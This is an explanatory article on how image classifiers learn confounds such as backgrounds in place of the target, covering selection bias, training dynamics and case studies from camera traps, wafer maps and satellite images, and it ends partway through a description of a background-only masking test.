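# Telling whether an image classifier learned the target or a confound

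## Cows on grass, camels on sand: what a confounded classifier is

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Wildlife surveys use classifiers to name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras, chip makers use them to sort manufacturing defects, and disaster responders use them to find damaged buildings in satellite images. A classifier learns to tell cows from camels by training on examples, and the rule it learns may concern something other than the animal. If all the cows in the examples stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a rule about the ground sorts the examples just as well as a rule about the animals, and the developer sees the same high score in both cases. A photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal the difference, because a rule about the ground would label it "camel".

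### How a classifier learns and how developers test it

A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness or colour of each pixel. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which multiply these numbers by adjustable values called weights, add up the products and repeat this over many layers to produce one score per label. The label with the highest score is the prediction. In the simplest case, the weights start out random and the predictions are no better than guessing. The developer then feeds in images that people have already labelled correctly. After each small batch, an algorithm calculates how far the scores were from the right labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

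The label is one word for the whole picture, so it does not mark where the cow is or what makes it a cow. In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give this lack of guidance as one reason a network can succeed in training by unintended means.

Low error on the training images proves little, since a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore keep back some of the labelled images, usually a random subset, as a held-out test set and measure accuracy on those. If the network does well in training but badly on the test set, it has overfitted, meaning its rule works only on the images it was trained on. If it does well on both, its rule works on new images from the same source, but not necessarily on images from elsewhere. A random split gives both sets the same mix of images, so any feature that accompanied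 the label in training also accompanies it in the test.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the limit with a toy problem in which a small network was trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on held-out images with the same arrangement. On images where position no longer went with shape, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned the location of the white patch. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: one based on shape, one based on position, and one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

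Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which images they work on. Many rules fail even on the training images. Overfitted rules work on the training images but fail on held-out ones. Shortcuts work on both but fail once conditions change, while the intended rule still works. An ordinary accuracy figure cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. To do that, a developer needs images that differ from the training sample in some chosen respect.

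### The cow on the beach and the camera traps

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which opens with three photographs of cows and the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial tagging service, returned for them. For cows on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach scene, its top five labels concerned water, shore and the absence of people, and none named an animal. For another picture by the water, the closest label was "mammal". These photographs only illustrate the problem, so the researchers used camera traps to measure it.

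A camera trap is a fixed camera triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Every animal that passes a given camera appears before the same rocks and bushes. Each place also has its own mix of species, so the background carries some information about which animal is likely. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal or other object. They trained on images taken on even days at ten locations and tested on images taken on odd days at the same locations. They also tested on images from nine other locations and kept the last location for tuning.

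On whole images without empty frames, the network mislabelled 19.06% at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. The researchers then cropped each picture to a box around the animal and trained again. This more than halved both error rates, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error was still more than twice as high at new locations. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Adding more pictures from the same cameras barely helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the available images per training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

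The experiment compared only error rates, which don't identify the cue the classifier used, so it can't establish how much of the gap is due to the background. A new location changes the camera, angle and light as well as the scenery, and a box around an animal still includes some of the ground. Later camera-trap researchers have interpreted the result with varying care. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, attributes the gap largely to repeated backgrounds that models learn to exploit. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) says more cautiously that classifiers "may rely on the backgrounds" of their training cameras, which is as much as the evidence supports. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a tendency "to learn the cameras as much as the animals", which usefully covers light and angle too.

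The 2018 error rates come from a network of that time, but the gap between training locations and new ones has persisted. Fergus cites a later study by Schneider and colleagues in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at its training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones. Researchers still use a four-location version of the Terra Incognita images as a benchmark. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *CRISP*, list an average accuracy at held-out locations of 47.8% for an older network with standard training and about 67% for the best methods on a modern one. These figures use a different selection of images and classes, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2018 results. Working systems can do better than the benchmark suggests. Fergus uses a detector to find the animal, then classifies the cropped image, and reports about 90% accuracy for broad species groups on pictures from contributors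 with no images in the training archive.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) added camels a year later in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, asking readers to imagine a collection of pictures in which, "due to a selection bias", most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on it would fail on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it would have learned to call green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. The cue is clear, but this was a thought experiment, and they reported no such network or measured error. Retellings tend to merge it with the camera-trap experiment by Beery and colleagues, which measured error without proving which cue caused it and had no camels. For example, Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, credit the cow-and-camel classifier to Beery and colleagues.

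Arjovsky and colleagues also use the example to explain why developers overlook the problem. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture, and 90% in another. This difference is a sign that the link between cows and pasture is unreliable. A developer who pools the two collections and shuffles them before splitting off a test set hides the difference.

### Target, confound, shortcut

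The target pattern is the feature of the image that the developer wants the classifier to use, which in this example is the animal. A confound is another feature, here the ground, that correlates with the label in the training sample but may not when the classifier is in use. A shortcut is a decision rule in the trained classifier that relies on a confound, and it works only while the confound correlates with the label. A network can ignore even a strong confound in its training sample, so finding a confound does not show what the network learned.

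Selection bias, one of several sources of confounds, arises when some combinations of target and context are more likely to enter the sample than others. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish links that exist in the world from links that data collection creates. Waterbirds live near water, whoever takes the pictures. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, that link comes from data collection alone. The link between cows and pasture probably comes from both, since cows graze there and people may also prefer to photograph the typical scene.

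Whether a feature is a confound depends on what the classifier is meant to identify. Steinmann and colleagues point out that somebody might want to sort birds by habitat, in which case the water is the target and the plumage is a distraction. Context can also be useful evidence. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues counted 2,209 images in a standard photograph collection that show skis with a person, and 29 that show skis without one. A classifier trained on such a collection may miss skis that lean against a wall. Singh and colleagues still wanted to keep the person as evidence, because a person on a slope does make skis more likely. They aimed for a classifier that recognises skis without a skier and is no less accurate when one is present.

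Whether a cue counts as a confound thus depends on what the developer intends. Bell and Wang studied how machine-learning researchers decide that a correlation is bad, and found few papers that used a formal causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether the cue was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether it could do harm. A pneumonia detector from 2018 had picked up a cue that fails all four tests, a metal token that technicians place on the patient in a slightly different position at each hospital. The criteria can also conflict. A texture too fine for a radiologist to see might be a reliable cue at every hospital, and a developer who wants to outperform radiologists would want the classifier to use it. For someone about to deploy a classifier, the most important question is whether the cue will hold on new data, which can't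 be answered until the developer has said where the classifier will be used.

In statistics, "confounder" has a stricter meaning. In causal inference, it is a variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome and so creates an association between them. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) uses this definition and treats selection bias as a separate source of false associations. By this definition grass is not a confounder, because it does not influence whether an animal is a cow. Steinmann and colleagues argue that in the waterbirds example the confounder, strictly speaking, is the bird, because its characteristics determine both where it lives and which label it gets. Most machine-learning papers instead use the word for the cue. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,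 Clever Hans* (2026) gives each image a "confounder label" that records a watermark, a background colour or the size of the object. Steinmann and colleagues would prefer to call such a cue a "shortcut". But an advantage of the looser usage is that it lets us name a cue in the data before we know whether the classifier relies on it.

### What counts as background in a layout

A layout is an image whose meaning depends on how its parts are arranged, such as a form, a chip design, a map of a silicon wafer or a town seen from above. Forms and wafer maps have no scenery, but they can still contain a confound, like the grass in photos of cows.

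On a receipt, the confound is the shop's template, the fixed layout its receipts share. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, examined a collection of 1,000 scanned receipts used to train programs to extract the business name, address, date and total. Receipts from one business have the same name, address and layout, and the number of receipts sharing a template ranged from 1 to 76. A program trained on a shop's receipts could find the total by its position on the page, but that rule fails on a receipt from a new shop. A classifier that sorts whole receipts can have the same problem. Suppose an accounts department wants to flag altered receipts, and most of the altered ones in its sample come from one restaurant. The restaurant's template then separates the classes about as well as any trace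 of alteration.

A wafer is a round disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, and each chip on it is a die. After testing, the factory draws a map that marks every die as working or failed. The pattern of failures, perhaps a ring at the edge or a long scratch, points to what went wrong in production. Here the grid of dies plays the part of the grass, because it varies with the size of the chip and so with the product. Tolani (2026), in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, took 25,513 wafer maps from eight defect classes, turned every failed die into a working one and trained a network on the blank grids that remained. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.3829, where Tolani puts random guessing at 0.125 and the same network design reached 0.8563 on the full maps. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages it over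 the classes, so that rare defects count as much as common ones.)

So the grid alone contains a good deal of information about the defect, though this does not prove that a network given the full map uses the grid. It is also not certain that the grid is a confound. Tolani suggests that certain layouts may be prone to certain defects during production, and a factory that will make the same products next year could reasonably use that link. For a factory about to introduce a new chip, the same cue is useless or harmful.

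In satellite images of a disaster, the surrounding street can be a confound, as grass is in photos of cows. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, note that buildings close together tend to suffer the same damage, so a model can score well by judging the neighbourhood instead of the building. In the standard collection, excluding floods, only 10% of the damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, the figure was 43%. A gas explosion or a missile can also destroy one house in an otherwise intact street, and a model that judges by the street will miss it. Guo and colleagues treat floods separately because the damage scale defines the label partly by the water around a house.

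Confounds in a layout are harder to notice than a meadow behind a cow, because the target and the confound consist of the same marks. Grass is easy to tell apart from a cow, and a developer who suspects the classifier relies on it can crop the image to the animal. In Tolani's maps, each cell is marked as no die, a working die or a failed die, and a failed die is part of both the defect and the grid. Cutting out the failed dies would leave a hole in the shape of the defect, so Tolani had to replace them with working ones. On a receipt, the shop's name and the total are both printed characters. In a ruined town, the target house and its neighbours are all roofs and rubble, and a prediction of heavy damage looks sensible to a person checking it, whether the classifier based it on the house or on the neighbours.

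The surroundings are also needed to identify the target. A ring of failures is an edge defect because of its position relative to the wafer's edge, so cropping, which helped so much with the camera traps, would remove the information that defines the label along with the confound. For the same reason, some protections against shortcuts can't be used. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons because of its design. A wafer classifier has to be sensitive to position, since failures at the centre and failures around the rim are different defects. Tolani therefore chose a final stage that preserves where in the image each filter responded, and a network built that way can respond to the outline of the grid as readily as to the ring of failures inside it.

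## How sample selection creates the false cue and why training adopts it

Selection bias can make the ground predict the animal in a collection of photographs even if it doesn't in the world. Let y stand for the label and a for the context, which here is the ground. By Bayes' rule, the share of each combination of label and context in the sample is

P(y, a | selected) = P(y, a) × P(selected | y, a) / P(selected)

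P(y, a) is the combination's share in the world, and P(selected | y, a) is the chance that a scene of that kind enters the sample. The combination's share in the sample is proportional to the product of these two terms, because the divisor is the same for every combination and only makes the shares add up to one.

### Independent in the world, linked in the sample

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that each animal stands on grass or sand equally often. Photographers keep 95% of the typical scenes (cows on grass, camels on sand) and 5% of the atypical ones. Of 4,000 scenes, 2,000 enter the sample.

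| Scene | In the world | Chance of selection | In the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Cow on sand | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Camel on grass | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Camel on sand | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |

In the world, half of the animals on grass and half of those on sand are cows, so the ground doesn't help identify the animal. In the sample, 950 of the 1,000 animals on grass are cows. Classifying every animal on grass as a cow and every animal on sand as a camel is right 95% of the time in the sample but 50% of the time in the world. Checking the labels and class balance wouldn't reveal the problem, because every label is correct and the sample has as many cows as camels and as much grass as sand.

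Selection links label and context when it favors particular combinations of the two. If cows and camels were equally common, half of each stood on grass, and photographers kept 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels regardless of the ground, the sample would contain four times as many cows as camels, but half of each species would still be on grass. When label y and context a are independent in the world, they stay independent in the sample only if P(selected | y, a) is the product of one factor that depends only on y and another that depends only on a.

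The odds ratio measures how strong the link is. In the sample, the odds of a cow are 19 to 1 on grass and 1 to 19 on sand, so the odds ratio is 361, compared with 1 in the world. The formula implies that the odds ratio in the sample equals the odds ratio in the world multiplied by the odds ratio for selection, so selection can also strengthen, cancel or reverse an existing link.

Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) tested an extreme form of selection on an industrial problem in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*. The task was to use a photograph of the batch code printed on the underside of a shampoo bottle to tell which of two manufacturers had made the bottle. The manufacturers' printers leave differences that even trained experts struggle to see. The researchers collected 3,090 images with five phone cameras, each used equally often for both manufacturers, and then deliberately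 left out some combinations of camera and manufacturer.

ResNet34, a standard network, identified the manufacturer in 97.4% of test images when trained on all the combinations. The researchers then trained it on iPhone and Samsung pictures of one manufacturer's bottles and Huawei and Redmi pictures of the other's. This made P(selected | y, a) one for four combinations and zero for the other six. Accuracy on the same balanced test set fell to 50.5%, about chance. The network assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture to the first manufacturer and nearly every Huawei and Redmi picture to the second.

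A control experiment rules out the smaller training set as the cause. When the researchers kept only the iPhone and Samsung pictures but included both manufacturers, the sample again covered four of the ten combinations, and accuracy was 95.7%. The network also did well on cameras that were not in the training set. Four other network designs scored between 50.5% and 57.3% with the linked cameras and at least 89% in the control.

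### Selection, common causes and real links

In the cow example, the animal and the ground both affect whether a picture enters the sample, so selection is a common effect of the two, called a collider in causal inference. Looking only at cases where a collider has one particular value can make otherwise independent causes correlated. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a paper on quantum physics, gives the example of a college that admits students for either academic or athletic excellence. Even if the two talents are unrelated among applicants, they are negatively correlated among students, because a student who is poor at sport must have been admitted for academic excellence.

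*Bell Correlations and Selection Bias (2026)* points out that selection can also hide a correlation when two things share a common cause. Suppose that rainfall makes grass grow and also makes a region suitable for cattle. Cows and grass then go together before anyone takes a photograph, but the link disappears among places with the same rainfall. A developer who collects every picture in one wet region might find no link between animal and ground, and then deploy the classifier across several climates where the link is strong.

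The remedy depends on what created the link. A random sample of the world would remove a link that photographers created but reproduce one that rainfall created. The developer can't distinguish the two from the sample alone, because the same counts of 950, 50, 50 and 950 could come from selective photographers in an evenly divided world or from a random sample of a world where 95% of cows stand on grass. In the second world, classifying by the ground would also be right 95% of the time in use, as long as conditions stayed the same.

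Steinmann and colleagues trace all links that arise in data collection back to selection bias, so we can find them by asking how each class of images got into the collection. The same question applies to the die grids that predicted defects in Tolani's wafer maps. The grids may have predicted defects because of how the factory makes those products or because of which maps engineers chose to label, and we can't tell which from the maps alone.

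### The best classifier for the sample calls the cow a camel

In this example, the classifier can also use a second cue, the animal's shape, which indicates the right animal 90% of the time. For a given animal, the shape cue's errors are independent of the ground. Among the sand scenes in the sample, the odds of a cow are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A cow is nine times as likely as a camel to have a shape that indicates "cow" (90% against 10%). When a cow on sand has such a shape, multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 19. The probability of "cow" is therefore 9/28, or about 32%, so the best possible classifier for this sample calls the animal a camel.

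On grass, the same shape gives odds of 171 to 1 in favour of a cow. Shape therefore changes the best classifier's confidence but never its label, because the ground outweighs shape whenever the two conflict. This classifier is right 95% of the time in the sample and 50% in the world, while a rule based on shape alone would be right 90% of the time in both.

Training has worked correctly here. A larger network, or more pictures selected in the same way, would only bring the result closer to this classifier. The classifier would follow shape over ground only if shape were more reliable than the ground is in the sample. If shape were right 99% of the time, the classifier would put the odds that a cow on sand is a cow at 99 to 19, a probability of about 84%.

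### Why a random held-out set cannot reveal the cue

If the developer sets aside a random 400 of the 2,000 selected pictures as a test set, about 380 will be typical, the same share as in training. The ground rule gets those 380 right and scores 95%, while the shape rule gets about 360 right and scores 90%. The shortcut therefore scores higher than the rule the developer wants, and someone who trains several classifiers and keeps the one with the highest score will keep one that uses the shortcut.

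A larger test set only makes the 95% estimate more precise, and repeating the random split gives the same answer. The developer never received the most informative scenes, because photographers discarded 1,900 of the 2,000 atypical ones.

A classifier that goes by the ground gets all of the 20 or so untypical pictures in the test set wrong. The developer could still detect this if they had recorded the ground in each picture and scored the untypical ones separately. Average accuracy can be high despite such errors. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures, 1,387 out of 162,000. Average test accuracy was 94.61%, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and context where the classifier does worst, was 40.35%.

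Scoring by group requires someone to have thought of the right context and a sample that contains exceptions. In the shampoo experiment, the linked cameras left no exceptions. When trained to identify the camera, ResNet34 was correct for 99.9% of images, so a random test set from that linked collection would probably have shown near-perfect accuracy. Splitting by source, described in a later section, is one way to get a more informative test.

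### When the target is the better cue and still loses

Selection fully explains the shortcut as long as the ground is a more reliable cue than shape in the sample. But in many image tasks the target determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, whatever is behind it. If shape were always right in the cow example, the best classifier for the sample would ignore the ground and work everywhere. Networks often learn the shortcut anyway, so training must be part of the explanation.

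Puli and colleagues reproduced this with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always gave the correct label, as +1 or −1. Another was a confound that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. They then tested the model on data where the confound agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% in the test, and test accuracy stayed below 50% even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

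The model had used the confound for the roughly 900 examples where it worked and had memorised the noise in the others. On new examples it was right about 90% of the time when the confound agreed with the label and about 30% when it didn't. Puli and colleagues attribute this to standard training, which, when a model can fit every example, approaches the smallest weights that keep every example at least a fixed distance from the decision boundary. Because the confound is ten times as large as the target, a small weight on it is enough to achieve that distance for the examples where it works. Adding small weights on the noise to cover the 100 exceptions requires smaller weights overall than relying on the target.

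*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing (2026)* gives a condition that connects this preference to the make-up of the sample. Let βc be the strength of the target in the input, βs the strength of the confound, and α the share of examples in which the confound agrees with the label. The confound dominates early learning when

βs × (2α − 1) > βc

For a linear model that starts from zero, the two sides are proportional to the first update that training makes to each weight. With α at 50%, as in the world of the cow example, the left side is zero. With α at 95%, as in the sample, the ground cue needs to be only about 11% stronger than the animal cue to dominate, even if the animal determines the label perfectly. In experiments on artificial data with these two cues, the model's behaviour changed at the predicted point.

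### How available a cue is

It is harder to say what makes a cue strong in a photograph than in a list of numbers. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training sample, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

The researchers varied predictiveness and availability independently by generating images that contained a circle and a square. The colour of each shape hinted at the label, and the area it covered set its availability. When the two colours were equally predictive, ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet34, relied more on the larger shape. When the researchers increased the circle's area by a factor of four, the network relied on the circle too much even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.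 This may help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does. The researchers also found that, in pictures of birds placed on land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds in the wrong habitat.

Hermann and colleagues also derived how a cue's scale in the input, a, trades off against the distance by which it separates the classes, μ, in a simple two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ. In their set-up, a cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of about 0.84. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate cue if that cue's scale is more than about one and a half times as large. The proof uses an approximation of the network, and the difference appears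 only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

They found no such bias in linear networks, which seems to contradict the experiment by Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because their artificial inputs contained only the two cues, whereas the 300 numbers in Puli and colleagues' experiment included plenty of noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions.

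Availability can be estimated before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects with different colours, shapes and textures, passed them through an untrained network and tested how easily a linear model could read each property from its upper layers. Colour was easiest, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images where two properties both predicted the label perfectly. The order was the same, with the trained networks representing colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture.

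In another experiment, they tested an easy cue against a harder, more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could read the easy cue from one half of the string, while the hard cue required combining values from the other half. They kept the hard cue's reliability at 90% and varied that of the easy cue. When the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard cue. The network had only 256 training examples, so this preference may partly reflect how much data the hard cue needs.

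### Simplicity bias

Training tends to find simple rules, and researchers call this simplicity bias. It helps explain why large networks work on new images instead of just memorising the training set, but it becomes a problem when the simple rule is a shortcut.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the cue allows. A cue that puts all cows on one side of a line and all camels on the other needs a boundary with one piece. If the classes alternate in seven bands, the boundary needs six pieces.

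In their main image experiment, the researchers joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle. One class always combined a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training four kinds of network on 50,000 such images, the researchers shuffled either the digits or the vehicles among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect, even though one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to classify the vehicles alone.

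The bias toward simple cues persisted even when the simple cue was less reliable than the harder ones. In one artificial dataset, a simple cue was right 95% of the time and many seven-band cues were each right 100% of the time. Networks trained on this data relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on held-out data. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the harder cues and scored 100%. The shortcut therefore lowered accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data, which sample selection alone can't explain.

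A later paper, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks (2026)*, disputes how complete this neglect is. It examined the strongest components of networks trained on the digits and vehicles and found that the networks generally do learn the vehicle half. So a network may contain information about the target even when its predictions depend on the confound.

It is also unclear whether simplicity drives the preference. *Position (2026)*, a paper on the study of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the class averages, then how input values vary together, and only later more complex patterns. Grass and sand differ in average colour, so a network that learns in this order would pick up the difference early. But the paper also suggests that training may favour patterns because they occur very often, and that nature or data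 collection makes simple patterns common. Both explanations predict that a network trained on a selected sample will rely on the ground early in training.

### What happens once the easy cue fits the data

Learning a cue early matters because the network may then learn the other cues less well. One possible reason is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The gradient determines how training changes the weights, and each picture contributes to it according to how wrong the current prediction is. In a two-class task trained with cross-entropy, the standard measure of error, a picture's contribution is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the score in favour of the correct label. At the start, m is near zero and the value is 0.5. When m reaches 5, the value is about 0.007, or roughly 75 times smaller.

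So once the network uses the ground to give high scores to the 1,900 typical pictures in the cow example, those pictures contribute little to learning the animal's shape. The 100 exceptions still contribute a lot, but the network can fit them either by learning shape or by memorising them, as the linear model did with noise. If there are no exceptions, as with the linked cameras, training puts almost no pressure on the network to learn the target.

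*Gradient Starvation* says that one cue starves another if strengthening the first would lower the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two linked cues of unequal strength. It also tests a remedy that penalises large scores, so that the easy cue can't push them as high. On the celebrity photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. The training pictures were the same, so selection alone did not force the original failure. However, the researchers tuned four settings for this task, which makes the size of the gain harder to interpret.

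Another experiment in the paper is weaker evidence for starvation. It used digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, less often than its colour did in training. The best classifier for the training sample would therefore follow the confound, as with the cow on sand.

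Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show how the size of each group in the sample affects learning. They use an approximation that divides what a network learns into independent patterns. The error for each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the step size and λ depends on the network and the data. If one pattern has a λ ten times as large as another's, the slower pattern still has 63% of its initial error when the faster one has 1%. In a linear network, patterns from larger groups have larger values of λ, so keeping mostly typical scenes makes the ground both more predictive and faster to learn.

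The imbalance can persist after training. In the simplest case that Lim and colleagues analyse, a trained network's output at the centre of a group is π/(V + π), where π is the group's share of the sample and V is the average variation within groups. A perfect output is 1. Suppose the four kinds of scene formed separate groups, with V equal to 1. The output would be 0.32 for cows on grass, which make up 47.5% of the sample, and 0.02 for cows on sand, which make up 2.5%. Ordinary variation between pictures would easily push the output for cows on sand to the wrong side of zero. If V were 0.01, the outputs would be 0.98 and 0.71, and the imbalance would hardly matter.

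This result uses squared error, which does not push scores ever higher, so the account by Puli and colleagues can't be the only explanation. Lim and colleagues also found that, on photographs of birds and celebrities, ResNet-18 learned the labels a shortcut would give more easily than the true labels. But they chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, which accounts for some of that agreement.

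The training algorithm also affects the order in which a network learns patterns. *To Use or not to Use Muon (2026)* compares ordinary gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, a newer algorithm. Gradient descent in simplified networks learns the strongest patterns one after another, while the simplified Muon learns them at more similar speeds. Learning at more similar speeds removes one form of simplicity bias but doesn't guarantee a better rule, and the paper cites evidence that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious cues.

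### How the amount of data changes the cue

More training data can make a network abandon a shortcut or adopt one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this happens by treating learning as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, plus the number needed to correct its errors on all N training images. A simple rule is cheap to describe but may need many corrections. A network should switch to a more complex rule when

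N > (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per image)

Suppose that shape is right 99% of the time and the ground is right 95% of the time. The shape rule saves about 0.21 bits per image compared with the ground rule. If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, the switch from ground to shape happens at about 9,700 images. If shape is right only 90% of the time, it saves nothing over the ground, and no amount of data from the same selection will cause the switch.

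Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with two confounds. The first was the digit's colour, which is simple. The second was a small watermark at the edge of the image, which was highly predictive but came in many patterns that a network had to learn one by one. As the training set grew, networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. The observed changes were gradual because real networks blend cues, while the theory compares rules that use entirely separate ones.

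The watermark resembles a receipt's template. If most of the altered receipts come from one restaurant, a network has to learn only one template, which is an easy shortcut even in a small sample. If the link between template and alteration is spread over hundreds of shops, the network has to learn hundreds of templates, and the theory predicts that it will do so only with a large collection. Adding more receipts from the same shops could then make the classifier worse on receipts from new shops.

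### Easy cues differ between kinds of image

A cue that is easy to learn in animal photographs may not be easy to learn in a layout. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged the widely held view that networks trained on everyday photographs rely mainly on texture. They weakened one kind of cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shapes. A version of the same network with more modern training kept 62% when they broke up local shapes, so reliance on those shapes depends on training as well as design.

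They also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. These results don't cover wafer maps or forms. For those, a developer can make a first estimate of which cue is more available, with little computation, by using the check that Hermann and Lampinen ran on untrained networks. If a simple linear model can decode the shop's template from an untrained network but not the traces of alteration, the template is the more available cue, and the developer has reason to test whether the trained network relies on it.

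## Hiding the target and seeing what accuracy remains

Machine-learning teachers often tell the story of a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It classified the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

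This probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares retellings from several decades, and none of them leads back to an original report. They differ on the decade, whether the tanks stood in sunshine or under cloud, and whether the network had to find tanks or tell American ones from Russian ones. In the earliest printed version in the essay, from 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus call the story a "legend". Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015) notes that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story almost word for word in a 1992 book but left out that qualification.

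The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the audience at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He had suggested that the picture with the tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't say that anyone had checked. Military research of this kind did exist. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper on it in 1964, and Kanal later recalled that their method for finding tanks in aerial photographs worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. O'Connor (2022) found declassified records of another secret programme, which tried from 1963 to 1966 to develop an early neural network into a tool for interpreting aerial photographs. Neither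 source mentions a network that learned the weather.

The essay argues that the story exaggerates the danger, since developers now standardise brightness, vary the training images and start from networks that already recognise many kinds of object. These measures make it hard for a classifier to learn the weather from brightness, but they don't remove other links between a target and its surroundings. In a well-documented case that also involves military vehicles, researchers uncovered such a link in radar images by hiding the vehicles.

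### The test step by step

In a background-only test, the developer hides the target and trains a classifier to predict the label from what remains. If the researchers in the story had painted over every tank and trained again, a high score would have been a sign that something other than the tanks separated the two sets. The developer needs to know where the target is in each image, usually from a box or outline that someone has drawn.

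1. Choose a mask that covers the largest target, with a margin for shadows and reflections, and use the same size in every image.
2. Centre the mask on the target and fill it with a constant value, in the training and test images alike.
3. Train a new network on the masked training images and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
4. Compare the result with the chance level, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. If some classes are more common than others, use the accuracy of always guessing the most common one.
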